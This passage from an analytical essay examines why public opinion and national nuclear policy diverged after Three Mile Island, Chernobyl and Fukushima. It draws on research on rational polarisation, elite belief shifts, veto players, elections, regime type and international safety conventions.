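The result is also a better guide to contained breakdowns than to catastrophes. After Fukushima, support for nuclear power fell in most countries, and they differed mainly in how much it fell. Different prior beliefs could explain some of that variation, even if everyone interpreted the accident in the same way. They probably can't explain all of it, because everyone's log-odds would then have changed by the same amount, and the reanalysis of the WIN-Gallup poll estimated a change about four times as large in China as in Brazil. The comparison is only suggestive, because these estimates describe how many people supported nuclear power rather than how dangerous each person thought it was.

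### Whether moving apart is irrational

Jern and colleagues argue that experiments like Plous's do not prove bias, because two people can reason equally well from the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. In their example, two spectators, Alice and Bob, glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice concludes that Smith is the better player because she thinks he is playing white, while Bob concludes that Jones is better because he thinks Smith is playing black.

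If a reactor's safety is the only thing that affects whether a contained breakdown happens, people who agree on how likely one is in a safe reactor and in an unsafe one must all revise their beliefs in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if another factor also affects the evidence and they disagree about it. In the chess game, that factor is who has the white pieces.

Jern and colleagues suggest that the further factor in Plous's experiment could be people's general view of technology. People who assume that machines inevitably break down, and that a safe plant is one that copes, would expect contained breakdowns at a safe plant, whereas people who regard any breakdown as a sign of danger would expect them at an unsafe one. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a possible explanation, because nobody measured what Plous's participants had assumed.

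They ran their own experiment to control those assumptions. They asked 417 people recruited online to diagnose an imaginary patient who had one of four diseases. The diseases belonged to two classes, and a chart showed how common each one was. Participants said which class they thought more likely, saw two contradictory test results, and then answered again.

In one version, the tests pointed to the most common disease in the more likely class and a very rare one in the other, so it made sense for participants to dismiss the rare result as an error and become more certain. In another version, the tests pointed to diseases that should have made them less certain. A third version, the control, gave them no good reason to change their minds.

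Participants tended to respond in the direction that follows from probability theory. When the researchers reminded them that both tests couldn't be accurate, 43% became more certain in the first version, compared with 22% in the control. In the second version, 63% became less certain, compared with 39%. But many people responded in the wrong direction, and without the reminder the most common response in the first version was to become less certain. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support" for their account. The experiment shows that some people's beliefs can move apart for good reasons, at least when they have no stake in the answer, though supporters and opponents of nuclear power usually have one.

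Lord, Ross and Lepper had anticipated part of this defence. They agreed that it is reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts a well-founded belief, such as one reporting a herbal cure for cancer. But they thought it was a mistake to discount the unwelcome study and then use the remaining evidence to strengthen the original belief. Jern and colleagues reply that this can be correct too. If two tests contradict each other and one is much less plausible, the other still counts as evidence.

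This defence explains why one supporter and one opponent might move apart, but Benoît and Dubra (2019) point out in *Apparent Bias* that it doesn't explain why, in Plous's experiment, supporters in general became more supportive and opponents more opposed. If people's views about safeguards were unrelated to their views about deterrence, some pairs would move apart, others would move closer, and the two groups as a whole would not separate.

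Benoît and Dubra explain the pattern by what the participants already knew. Most had heard of the false alarm before the experiment. Those who thought the working safeguards mattered more than the original malfunction would have found it reassuring at the time, which would have helped make them supporters, while those who thought the malfunction mattered more would have become opponents. When both groups then read a fuller account of the incident, each applied the same standard as before and moved further toward the position it already held.

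This explanation makes predictions that do not follow from a general tendency to defend one's beliefs. Opposing groups should move further apart when new evidence is ambiguous in the same way as the evidence they already have, but not when it is ambiguous in an unfamiliar way, because people's reactions would then have little to do with which side they were on. Experts who know the same facts but still disagree should be especially likely to move apart, since their disagreement must come from how they interpret those facts, and each will probably interpret the next case as they did the earlier ones. If this is right, another contained reactor accident would mostly harden existing positions in a country that has argued about such accidents for decades, while a new kind of accident could divide people along different lines.

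The philosopher Kevin Dorst agrees that people can polarise rationally but thinks these explanations fail to address how predictable polarisation is. We can often predict which way someone's opinions will move, for example when they join a group whose members nearly all agree. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that the usual Bayesian assumptions rule this out. Under those assumptions, a person's present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, so someone who expects to become more confident should already be more confident. Dorst calls this requirement the "martingale property" in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*.

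Suppose officials in Country A think there is a 50% chance of a contained breakdown over some period if their reactors are safe and a 40% chance if they are dangerous. This gives the ratio of 0.8 used earlier, so a contained breakdown would lower their estimate of the chance that the reactors are dangerous from 5% to about 4%. If no such breakdown happens, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and their estimate must rise to about 6%. Officials who become more confident whatever happens are therefore not following Bayes' rule. If contained breakdowns reassure them, some other outcome must worry them, most plausibly an accident that the safeguards fail to contain.

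Plous's experiment recorded people's initial views and how those views changed, but both bias and honest disagreement about safeguards can produce the pattern it found. We could learn more about bias by asking people before an event what they would count as evidence against their view. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of beliefs about climate change, takes a related approach by fitting Bayesian models to experimental data to identify which factors contribute to polarisation.

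### From individual opinions to political elites

Ministers, companies, experts and campaigners in the same country hold different prior beliefs, and who holds which belief matters as much as the average. The most detailed evidence on how these disagreements changed after Fukushima comes from discourse network analysis, which maps them using the claims people make in public.

Researchers collect newspaper articles and record the date, speaker, organisation and claim for every relevant statement, along with whether the speaker accepted or rejected the claim. They then draw a network in which lines join speakers who made the same claims, with thicker lines between those who share more claims. People who agree with each other form clusters. Someone who shares claims with several clusters is central to the network, with few steps between them and everyone else. Comparing networks from before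 and after an event shows who changed sides and who followed.

Rinscheid (2015), in *Crisis, Policy Discourse, and Major Policy Change*, used this method to compare Germany and Japan. He concluded that a crisis can cause major policy change if a minority is already promoting an alternative, which he calls an "anchor" for change. If everyone in a policy subsystem agrees beforehand, they face little pressure and make only small adjustments.

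*Why do junctures become critical?* (Rinscheid, Eberlein and colleagues, 2020) added Canada and examined how a change of belief spreads. The version in Rinscheid's dissertation used 1,956 statements from 558 articles, all from one newspaper in each country. Before the accident, the three countries had similar numbers of reactors per person and relied on nuclear power to a similar degree, so these factors can't easily explain why only Germany decided to give up nuclear power.

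The researchers looked for what they call a joint belief shift, in which a few well-connected people abandon the existing policy, others notice, and soon most of those involved expect the policy to change. "Belief" here includes expectations about what other people will support, so a politician could take part in the shift without changing their mind about reactor safety.

Politicians' reluctance to speak out before their colleagues do helps explain why a group can turn against a policy so quickly. In a group of ten politicians who privately doubt a policy, the first might speak out alone, the second once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten will soon have changed sides. If the second politician instead waits for two colleagues, no one follows the first, even though the group's private doubts are almost the same.

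### Germany, Japan and Canada after Fukushima

German politics was already divided over nuclear power in the six months before the accident. Supporters had just extended the lives of the country's reactors, but opponents outnumbered them in the newspaper debate and had a detailed alternative. The opponents included environmental campaigners, opposition parties, municipal power companies and renewable energy associations. In September 2010, two-thirds of Germans opposed the extension. Merkel had supported it rather reluctantly and was one of the few in the pro-nuclear camp who shared some claims with its opponents.

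Within three days of Merkel's change of course on 14 March 2011, many other former supporters of nuclear power were expressing doubts. Rinscheid lists the ten most central politicians who had supported the extension, and all ten said that Fukushima had changed the conditions for nuclear power. The heads of the power companies RWE and E.ON also acknowledged this, but they warned about energy prices and tried and failed to slow the exit.

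Before the accident, nearly everyone in Japan's nuclear debate supported nuclear power, including ministers, power companies, reactor manufacturers and the main business federation. Their most common claim was that Japan should export its technology. After the accident, one group defended existing policy, another wanted stricter safety checks without abandoning nuclear power, and a small third group wanted to replace it with renewable energy.

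The third group included the prime minister, Naoto Kan, who in July 2011 called for a gradual move to a society without nuclear power. Of the ten most central people in the Japanese debate, only Kan said that Fukushima had changed the conditions. His economy minister, Banri Kaieda, was more central than Kan and wanted nuclear power to remain a major source of energy. Kan secured a law to support renewable energy but had to resign before he could establish an exit from nuclear power. When Yoshihiko Noda's government proposed an exit in 2012, Japan's largest business associations lobbied against it, and Noda backed down.

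Kan's failure suggests that having a leader in a central position is not enough to change policy. He was the head of government and well connected in the network, but he lost his ties to the nuclear industry's political and business allies when he changed sides, and he had no strong opposing coalition to join. Merkel, in contrast, could adopt a policy that much of German society had already worked out and defended.

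The Canadian debate had been much quieter. Most of the country's reactors are in Ontario, where the provincial government, industry, scientists and unions supported them. After Fukushima, critics became more numerous, coordinated better and increasingly argued that nuclear power was too expensive. Some people in the industry also said the accident had changed the conditions, but they meant only that they would have to meet higher safety standards. No central supporter changed sides. Ontario was also giving up coal, which made it harder to do without nuclear power, and supporters increasingly argued that reactors protected the climate.

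People could use the same words to express different beliefs. Merkel and the Canadian nuclear industry both said that Fukushima had changed the conditions, but she was preparing to close reactors and the industry was preparing to improve them. Counting how many people acknowledged the accident's importance would not have revealed this difference.

The three cases fit the idea that an organised alternative has to exist before an accident, but they can't show that this is always true. Like Hoffman and Durlak's comparison, this one leaves out Italy and Switzerland. The choice of newspapers may matter too, because Japanese journalists depended heavily on official sources and their coverage could have made the country's elite look more united than it was.

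The German evidence is also weaker because all ten politicians on Rinscheid's list belonged to the governing parties, and most spoke after Merkel had announced the suspension of her government's policy. They may have come to see reactors as more dangerous, expected voters to punish anyone who still defended them, or followed Merkel. Rinscheid and his co-authors say they can't establish anyone's motives. They argue that even a powerful prime minister in Japan or Canada would have met fierce resistance and found few allies. This seems plausible, but no prime minister in either country had both Merkel's authority and her wish to change course, so the comparison can't separate the effect of her position from that of the long German argument that preceded it.

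## How elections, institutions and regime type shape the response

Merkel's change of course became law in less than four months, while Kan's never did. Besides finding allies, a government has to win elections, hold its coalition together, and get its laws past courts, upper houses and sometimes voters. Each of these can speed up or block the response to a disaster, depending on what the government is trying to change.

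### Elections and parties

A government facing an election has a reason to respond quickly to an accident, and the easiest quick response is often to postpone a decision. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Netherlands was about to hold a national election, and the choice of a site for two new nuclear power stations had become controversial. Because of the election, the government acted sooner, putting off the decision and ordering new studies of whether the stations were safe and necessary. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) argue in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* that this deprived Dutch opponents of nuclear power of their best opportunity. The election thus also helped to keep the protest small. Opponents held few rallies, and only a few dozen people came.

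After the Three Mile Island accident, Sweden's parties postponed the issue of nuclear power by agreeing to hold a referendum after the general election, which was about six months away. According to Grossman's *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power Policies in Europe*, the referendum led to a planned phase-out, while policy hardly changed in France and Germany, which also had large nuclear programmes.

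In March 2011, German Chancellor Merkel suspended her own nuclear policy 13 days before the state election in Baden-Württemberg. Her party lost power there, and she then made Germany's nuclear exit permanent, so the wish to win that election can't fully explain her decision.

Party competition affects whether and when public alarm changes policy. Germany's Social Democrats, then in opposition, responded to Chernobyl by calling for an end to nuclear power within ten years. They could not act on this until they returned to government in 1998 with the Greens, and the coalition agreed on an exit in 2000. Belgium's exit law of 2003 also came from a coalition that included Green parties. Neither decision came soon after an accident. Chernobyl may have contributed to Germany's decision, but a researcher who looked only at the two years after the accident would have missed it.

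French voters had less choice over nuclear power. While in opposition, the Socialists had supported the anti-nuclear movement, but after taking office in 1981 they continued the nuclear programme almost unchanged. Even after Chernobyl, all the major parties supported nuclear power.

### Veto players and referendums

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement a government needs in order to change policy, such as a coalition partner or an upper house. Suppose the law allows reactors to run for another 40 years, and that any change needs the consent of both the government and an upper house. After an accident, the government would like to cut the limit to 10 years and the upper house to 35. If each prefers whatever is closest to its own position, the upper house will accept any limit between 30 and 40 years, so the government can get no lower than 30. More generally, if the existing limit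 is q and the most reluctant veto player wants v, the lowest limit it will accept is

2v − q

The lowest possible limit here is 2 × 35 − 40 = 30 years. If the accident had not changed the upper house's position, v would still be 40 and the law would stay the same, however worried the government was. Adding a coalition partner that wanted 20 years would make no difference, but adding one that wanted 38 would raise the lowest possible limit to 36. The number of veto players therefore matters less than how reluctant the most reluctant one is.

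Veto players also protect a reform after a government has adopted it. The Swiss parliament has voted to lift the country's ban on new reactors, but opponents have forced a referendum. A country with few veto players can react faster to an accident and can also reverse its decision faster when attention fades.

Research on protest movements seems to suggest the opposite, that more institutions make change easier. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, studied anti-nuclear movements in 18 wealthy democracies before Chernobyl. He measured each political system's openness by the relationship between the executive and the legislature, federalism, a second parliamentary chamber, referendums, courts' power to review decisions, and the number of parties. These features give protesters more ways to influence policy, but several also create veto players.

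The two views are compatible because political deadlock tends to block proposed reactors but keep existing ones running. A proposed reactor needs many approvals, and its opponents may need to win only once, in a court or a state government. A running reactor usually needs no new law, so people who want to close it have to win at every stage. Kolb expected movements to do better where they only had to prevent a country from adopting nuclear power, and found that the value of different political opportunities did depend on a movement's goal. Austria is an intermediate case because it finished the Zwentendorf plant in 1978, but voters prevented it from opening in a referendum that year.

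A referendum can come months or years after a disaster, depending on who calls it and when. In March 2011 the Italian government postponed its nuclear plans by a year, much as the Dutch government had done in 1986. But its opponents had started the referendum process before Fukushima, and in June 94% of those who voted rejected nuclear power. In Switzerland, by contrast, voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new reactors in 1990, four years after Chernobyl.

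### Regulators and owners

An independent regulator can order safety improvements without waiting for a new law, but it usually has no authority to decide whether a country should have nuclear power at all. Leaving the response to a regulator therefore tends to narrow the debate. In March 2012, the American regulator issued safety orders based on Fukushima, and the United States approved two new reactors the same month. The regulator's independence gave opponents of nuclear power little chance to stop construction.

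State ownership of reactors could make a government either more or less willing to abandon nuclear power. A government that owns reactors loses money if it closes them, but it can halt construction without compensating private shareholders. France's state-controlled power company kept its reactors running after Fukushima, while Taiwan's state-owned company eventually had to seal its unfinished fourth plant. Germany's reactors belonged mainly to private companies, which failed to prevent the nuclear phase-out. Ownership may affect the speed and cost of carrying out a government's decision more than the decision itself.

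### Comparing countries after Fukushima

*Policy Change or Policy Intractability in Post-Crisis Landscape?* (Chien, 2013) examines why countries responded differently to Fukushima. It compares three countries it classifies as having changed their nuclear policy (Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy) with three it classifies as having kept theirs (the United States, France and India). Chien collected officials' statements from a news database and used narrative policy analysis, which examines the stories officials tell about a problem. The paper also compares the countries' elections, their experience of earlier accidents, and where the debate took place.

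Elections seemed to affect how countries responded. In Switzerland's federal election of October 2011, the Green Liberals, who opposed nuclear power, rose from 3 seats to 12. In Taiwan, the unfinished fourth plant was a central issue in the presidential election of January 2012. Italy had no general election, but Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi was unpopular. In these three countries, people debated nuclear power mostly in campaigns and referendums, while in the other three the debate took place mostly in technical agencies, national governments and international meetings.

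Chien records no election in France, but the French elected a president in April and May 2012, a few months after Taiwan did. The winner, François Hollande, had promised the cut in nuclear power that became law in 2015, so France may be evidence that elections matter, but with a later effect. Taiwan is also a doubtful example of an election accompanied by a change of policy, since it continued building its fourth nuclear plant for some time after the accident.

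The officials' statements do not explain the outcomes well either. Chien interprets those from Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy as less confident than the others. But the Italian minister for economic development said "Turning back is unimaginable", which sounds like a defence of the government's nuclear plans, and Taiwan's premier argued that the island was on a more stable fault line than Japan. Both men were trying to reassure people. The Italian government's official message favoured nuclear power, but it lost control of the decision because voters could make it themselves.

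Other differences, such as the size of the nuclear industry, divide the six countries as neatly as elections do. The United States had 104 reactors, France 58 and India 20, while Chien lists five nuclear plants in Switzerland, three in Taiwan and none in Italy. In these six cases, the countries with large nuclear industries resisted change, but Germany and Japan also had many reactors and both announced an exit.

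With so few countries, a perfect match can easily be a coincidence. There are 20 ways to divide six countries into two labelled groups of three. An irrelevant factor that three of the countries share therefore has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of matching the division between change and no change exactly, in one direction or the other. If a researcher checked ten such factors and they were independent, the chance that at least one would match is

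1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Because the countries were chosen by whether their policies changed, the comparison also can't show how often elections lead to change. Measuring that rate would require including countries that held an election but didn't change their policies.

A second six-country study, Chien (2014), in *Crisis and Essence of Choice*, looked only at European countries (Germany, France, Spain, Sweden, Italy and Switzerland). It used punctuated equilibrium theory, according to which policy stays stable for long periods and then changes abruptly, and identified elections, past experience and the institutional setting as influences on how policymakers distribute their attention. All three factors are plausible, but six countries are too few to fully separate their effects. Even if each factor had only two values, there would be eight possible combinations, so at least two would have no example.

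The role of past experience is particularly uncertain. Chien's 2013 paper found that earlier nuclear accidents did not reliably predict how countries responded to Fukushima. The United States had experienced Three Mile Island and kept its policy, while Taiwan had never had a serious accident. Past experience may matter more within Europe, where Chernobyl affected many countries, or a pattern may simply be easier to find in a different set of six countries.

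*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) follows 12 established democracies from March 2011 to March 2013, using news agency reports, newspaper editorials, public surveys, and records of legislation and parliamentary activity. The analysis suggests that an accident is more likely to change policy when protest is intense, in line with public opinion and backed by major political allies. It also suggests that protest is more likely to become intense when opponents can draw on an existing debate and on organisations they have already built.

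This combination would explain why public alarm and a sympathetic prime minister were not enough in Japan, where opponents of nuclear power had few major allies. However, Bernardi and colleagues offered their hypotheses as a guide for future research. They developed them from these 12 democracies, so a test would need other accidents or other countries.

France and Germany may have had more in common than their decisions suggest. In *The Rejection of Risk*, Arnhold reconstructed how both countries made their decisions and interviewed people about them. Political leaders in each country rejected the idea that technical risk management should settle the matter and claimed responsibility for the decision themselves. Arnhold found a similar shift in political language and only limited policy change in both countries.

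Whether German policy changed only a little depends on whether we compare it with the policy before or after Merkel's extension. Either way, if leaders in both countries took control in much the same way, that similarity can't explain why one government closed reactors and the other kept them. The explanation would have to be what those leaders wanted, or what they thought voters and allies would accept.

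### Chernobyl and the size of the threat

Chernobyl is a better test of whether the danger itself or the political situation determines a country's response. Unlike Fukushima, it spread radioactive material over much of Western Europe, with far more in some places than others. If the danger mattered most, the places with the most fallout should have reacted most strongly.

Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, published in 1986, the year of the accident, had already offered a political explanation for differences between anti-nuclear movements. It compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany by how open their political systems were to new demands and how capable their governments were of carrying out policy. France had a relatively closed system and a strong government. West Germany's system was also fairly closed, but its government was weaker,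 so protesters could more easily obstruct construction even if they could not rewrite policy.

According to *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, an earlier article in *Resources*, protest in France was as widespread and intense as elsewhere, but courts, parties and local governments could not turn it into policy. A long-standing lack of opposition therefore does not fully explain France's weak response to Chernobyl.

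Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests and participants in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, using one national newspaper from each country. After Chernobyl, protest rose sharply in Germany. In Switzerland a few large demonstrations drew more participants than before. France had slightly more protests but no significant increase in participation, and the Netherlands had no increase in either.

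German protesters already had a target before the Chernobyl accident, because the government was planning a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. The Social Democrats had opposed the plant since 1984, and 80,000 people had demonstrated against it less than a month before the accident. Swiss protesters could link Chernobyl to a planned power station at Kaiseraugst, but the government postponed that project in October 1986, which stopped the protest from growing further.

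Federalism made it harder for the West German government to reassure people after Chernobyl. The government said there was no acute danger to health, but it could not make state and local authorities agree. Several banned the sale or consumption of fresh vegetables, closed playgrounds and swimming pools, or cancelled sports events, which helped spread alarm. The historian Karena Kalmbach, interviewed in Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood chance even without Chernobyl*, attributes the creation of Germany's environment ministry to the resulting confusion between the states.

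The best evidence that the severity of a threat matters little to how countries respond comes from the French-German border after Chernobyl. In Kehl, Germany, officials told children not to play on the grass, and farmers left lettuces unharvested. Across the Rhine, around Strasbourg, the French authorities declared similar lettuces harmless. The fallout can't have differed enough between the two sides to explain the different responses.

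The comparison of whole countries is less convincing. Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that Western European countries did not differ substantially in the weeks after the accident, because radiation varied so much from place to place and nobody could assess it reliably. But the average first-year doses they cite were higher in Germany and Switzerland than in France and the Netherlands, and protest also increased more in the first two. In these four cases, the size of the threat and the political opportunity for protest therefore predict nearly the same pattern of protest.

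Comparing countries with even higher doses helps to distinguish the two explanations, because their policies differed despite similar exposure to fallout. Austria, Finland and Italy had the highest average doses. Italy closed its reactors, Finland kept its running, and Austria had none in operation.

Koopmans and Duyvendak also compared public opinion in eight countries with how much of its planned nuclear capacity each had built. The first two columns below show the percentage of people who thought the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who thought it worthwhile. The last column compares the share of electricity that nuclear power provided in 1988 with the share each country had planned in 1974.

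| Country | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Share of plan achieved by 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | −3 | 103% |
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 132% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 84% |
| Germany | 11 | 19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0% |

(The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.)

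In 1978, opposition to nuclear power was only weakly related to how much of its nuclear plan a country achieved (r = 0.28), and it tended to be higher where countries achieved more, the opposite of what we might expect. By 1987 the relationship was strong (r = −0.81), with more opposition where countries had built less. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people's attitudes followed the success or failure of the anti-nuclear movement. They argue that people adapted to a nuclear programme that seemed unstoppable, but took a stalled programme as a sign that something was wrong with it.

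Italy only partly fits this argument. It had built little of its nuclear programme by 1986, but it closed its remaining reactors only after Chernobyl and a referendum, so opinion helped change policy. With eight countries, one or two cases like this matter a great deal. Opinion and policy probably influence each other.

The figures are compatible with Chernobyl having worried the French and the Belgians. Hofrichter and Reif (1990), in *Evolution of Environmental Attitudes in the European Community*, found that the accident had a clear and lasting effect on attitudes in every country they studied. Support for nuclear power in France could have risen between 1978 and early 1986, fallen after Chernobyl, and still ended up higher than in 1978. Political institutions seem to have affected people's ability to act on their alarm more than whether they were alarmed.

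### Accidents in democracies and other regimes

Democratic governments should respond more to a frightened public, because voters can remove them. In *Splitting Atoms*, Fuhrmann (2012) analysed reactor construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000 and found that major accidents made countries substantially less likely to build reactors. The effect was especially strong in democracies and in countries that had not already invested in nuclear power. The stronger effect in countries without prior investment fits the argument about veto players, since it is easier to prevent a first reactor than to close an existing industry.

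*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), likewise finds that democracies account for most of the worldwide slowdown in nuclear growth after Chernobyl. It attributes this partly to the influence of fossil fuel interests on elected politicians. In the United States, coal, oil and gas companies gave more to congressional campaigns after the accident. Larger donations to a member of Congress were also associated with more votes against nuclear power after the accident but not before.

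British mining unions officially sponsored some members of parliament. After Chernobyl, these members became much more likely than others, including other Labour members, to speak against nuclear power. They did not talk more about other safety or public health issues, which suggests a general concern for safety was not their main reason. Elections therefore give rival industries a way to take advantage of an accident, as well as giving worried citizens a voice.

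But democracy may not explain the difference. Makarin and colleagues acknowledge that the democracies also had the largest economies and the most reactors at the time. Rich countries with many reactors might have slowed construction anyway as demand for electricity grew less quickly. The American industry was already in decline, and because reactors take years to build, some of the shortfall in new plants after 1986 may be due to a lack of orders a decade earlier.

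A statistical comparison of 90 countries after Fukushima unexpectedly found that those with higher scores for "voice and accountability", which measures how far citizens can choose their government and speak, organise and publish freely, were less likely to change their nuclear programmes. Media openness and political stability, however, had a positive relationship with decisions about nuclear energy. These results are difficult to interpret because the accountability measure also includes press freedom. When two measures overlap this much, it can be difficult to separate their effects statistically, and they may appear to work in opposite directions.

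This result could also arise from differences in which countries had reactor plans to abandon. Many democracies had given up building reactors long before 2011, or had never started. *Nuclear Power Worldwide* (Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues, 2020) found that countries that might build their first reactor tend to be less democratic than others. The made-up figures below show how this could mislead a researcher.

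| | More accountable countries | Less accountable countries |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 50 | 40 |
| Countries with plans for new reactors | 10 | 24 |
| Countries that dropped their plans | 6 | 8 |
| Share of all countries that changed | 12% | 20% |
| Share of countries with plans that changed | 60% | 33% |

In this example, less accountable governments change policy more often overall, but only because more of them have a policy to change. Among the countries with plans, the accountable ones are almost twice as likely to drop them. This may not explain the 90-country result, but it shows why that result need not contradict Fuhrmann's. He studied reactor construction over 35 years that included several accidents, whereas the later comparison covered policy changes after one accident. Neither study shows that democracy in general makes governments respond more or less strongly to disasters.

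### China's pause after Fukushima

China responded about as quickly as any democracy. On 16 March 2011, five days after the earthquake, the State Council, China's cabinet, suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered safety inspections of reactors in operation and under construction. It resumed approvals in October 2012, but limited them to a small number of coastal sites for the next few years and required new reactors to meet stricter safety standards.

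The Pulitzer Center exaggerates when it describes China's reaction as faster and more substantial than that of any other country with nuclear power. Merkel announced Germany's suspension two days before China's, and Germany then closed eight reactors. China's response was still substantial. It included a new safety plan and a move from older reactors to "Generation III+" designs, many of which can cool themselves for a time without outside power.

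China's government could pause and restart its nuclear programme without winning an election or a referendum. Public support for nuclear power fell, but opponents had no party or independent court through which they could make the suspension permanent. Demand for electricity was also growing quickly, and China wanted to continue its large building programme. The United States, Britain and France kept their nuclear programmes too, so a lack of democracy was not necessary for that outcome.

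The speed of the Chinese decision also doesn't show how well the new safety rules worked. The Pulitzer Center reports that foreign observers and China's State Research Office, a relatively independent body, worried about whether the country's system for licensing and regulating reactors was effective. Those concerns grew after Fukushima as the industry continued to expand.

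## What brings national responses closer together

Germany and China both suspended parts of their nuclear programmes just after Fukushima, but their policies soon diverged. A shared problem can lead governments to respond in the same way for a while, but their policies usually stay similar only if something else keeps them aligned. Besides similar problems, Holzinger and Knill list four causes of policy convergence: imposition, legal harmonisation, regulatory competition, and communication between governments.

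### Five routes to convergence

Governments that face similar problems may act alike without any contact, just as people open umbrellas when it rains. But some people put on a hat or look for shelter instead, and governments also choose different responses. Independent reactions therefore usually make countries similar only in that they all acted, as Holzinger and Knill explain in *Theoretical framework* (2008). A disaster presents many governments with the same problem on the same day, but they can still respond in different ways. After Fukushima, all ten countries compared earlier reviewed their safety rules, but only four decided against nuclear power.

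Holzinger and Knill expect countries to converge most on whether they have a policy at all, less on its instruments, and least on the settings of those instruments. They and Peter Hall, who sees settings as the easiest thing to change, can both be right, because a government can easily change a setting and still end up with a different one from its neighbour. For example, if two countries introduce compulsory inspections and each independently picks one of ten equally likely intervals, they have only a 10% chance of choosing the same one.

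Imposition means a powerful state or international organisation makes others adopt a policy, for example as the condition of a loan. A disaster can give the stronger side a new condition to insist on. Lithuania had to close its two Chernobyl-type reactors to join the European Union, and it shut the second in 2009, 23 years after the accident. Holzinger and Knill treat changes made to qualify for EU membership as legal harmonisation, because they doubt anyone can clearly separate a voluntary agreement from one that a weaker country could hardly refuse.

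Legal harmonisation occurs when governments accept the same international obligations and comply with them. It makes countries' responses more alike if the obligations are specific and someone can enforce them. The EU has a court that can fine its members, while most treaties have nothing comparable. A disaster creates public demand for a treaty, but governments may still be unwilling to give up control.

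Regulatory competition can make rules weaker or stricter. If strict rules make production expensive, governments may relax them to keep firms from moving abroad. Product rules often become stricter instead, because regulators in a large market can refuse goods they consider unsafe, and manufacturers prefer one strict standard to several incompatible ones. A disaster gives importing countries a reason to refuse an aircraft or a medicine, but they have much less power over how a neighbour generates its electricity.

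Communication includes learning from other countries, working out solutions with them, and copying them. A disaster encourages copying in particular, because governments have little time to analyse the alternatives. They may also conclude that acting is right because many other countries have already done so.

Holzinger and Knill cite a model in which governments revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and therefore converge if they have the same information. That prediction can fail after a single accident, which may push countries with different prior beliefs further apart, as in the example of Countries A and B.

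Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, tested three of the routes on 40 environmental policies in 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000. The countries' policies became much more alike, mainly because of legal harmonisation and to a considerable extent because of communication. Regulatory competition seemed to play no part. Most of these policies did not follow a disaster, so the study is a better guide to what brings policies closer together over decades than to how countries respond in the weeks after an accident.

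### Nuclear safety after Chernobyl

Before 1986, governments had few binding obligations to one another on the safety of nuclear power plants. They had long accepted such rules for ships and aircraft, which cross borders, but a reactor stays in one country, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Chernobyl's fallout showed that a reactor accident could endanger other countries.

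On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires governments to notify other countries of an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries request and provide emergency help. Fifty countries signed both at once, including the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

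After Chernobyl, negotiators needed only four months to produce a treaty because they could use existing voluntary guidelines as a draft. IAEA members had developed the guidelines after the Three Mile Island accident, when they considered a binding agreement but expected it to take too long. The agency issued them in 1984 and 1985.

The notification convention also required little of governments, and none had to alter a reactor. It covers only releases that are likely to cross a border and affect another country's safety, and a government can insist that others keep its information confidential. The Netherlands wanted countries to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference left this for later discussion. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". The convention took effect a month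 later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

It is less clear how much the convention would have helped in April 1986. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the Chernobyl accident, and its delegation said that officials had not understood how serious it was. If so, a duty to report would not have helped much.

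Governments took much longer to agree on rules for the reactors themselves. In 1991, Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, who would later lead the country's ethics commission after Fukushima, proposed a convention on nuclear safety. About 100 experts from 45 countries then spent two years drafting it. Countries with few or no reactors, most of them European, wanted detailed standards, and some wanted compulsory international controls. The final convention was instead a single text based on broad principles, as countries with large nuclear industries had wanted.

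The United States and some other governments thought compulsory nuclear safety standards would infringe national sovereignty, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. GAO urged the State Department to reconsider, but later recorded that the department had refused and had supported a convention of principles instead.

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl. It is legally binding but has no penalties. Every three years, each country submits a report on its nuclear safety, and the other countries ask questions about it. The drafters hoped that countries would improve safety out of self-interest and because their peers were watching.

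Review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety can make countries' reports more alike than their practices. At the 2005 review meeting, the parties concluded that every country present was complying. Japan reported in 2010 that it had implemented the convention, a few months before the Fukushima accident. Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, argues that Japan had apparently not met its obligations on independent regulation and safe sites.

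### Stress tests and the Vienna Declaration

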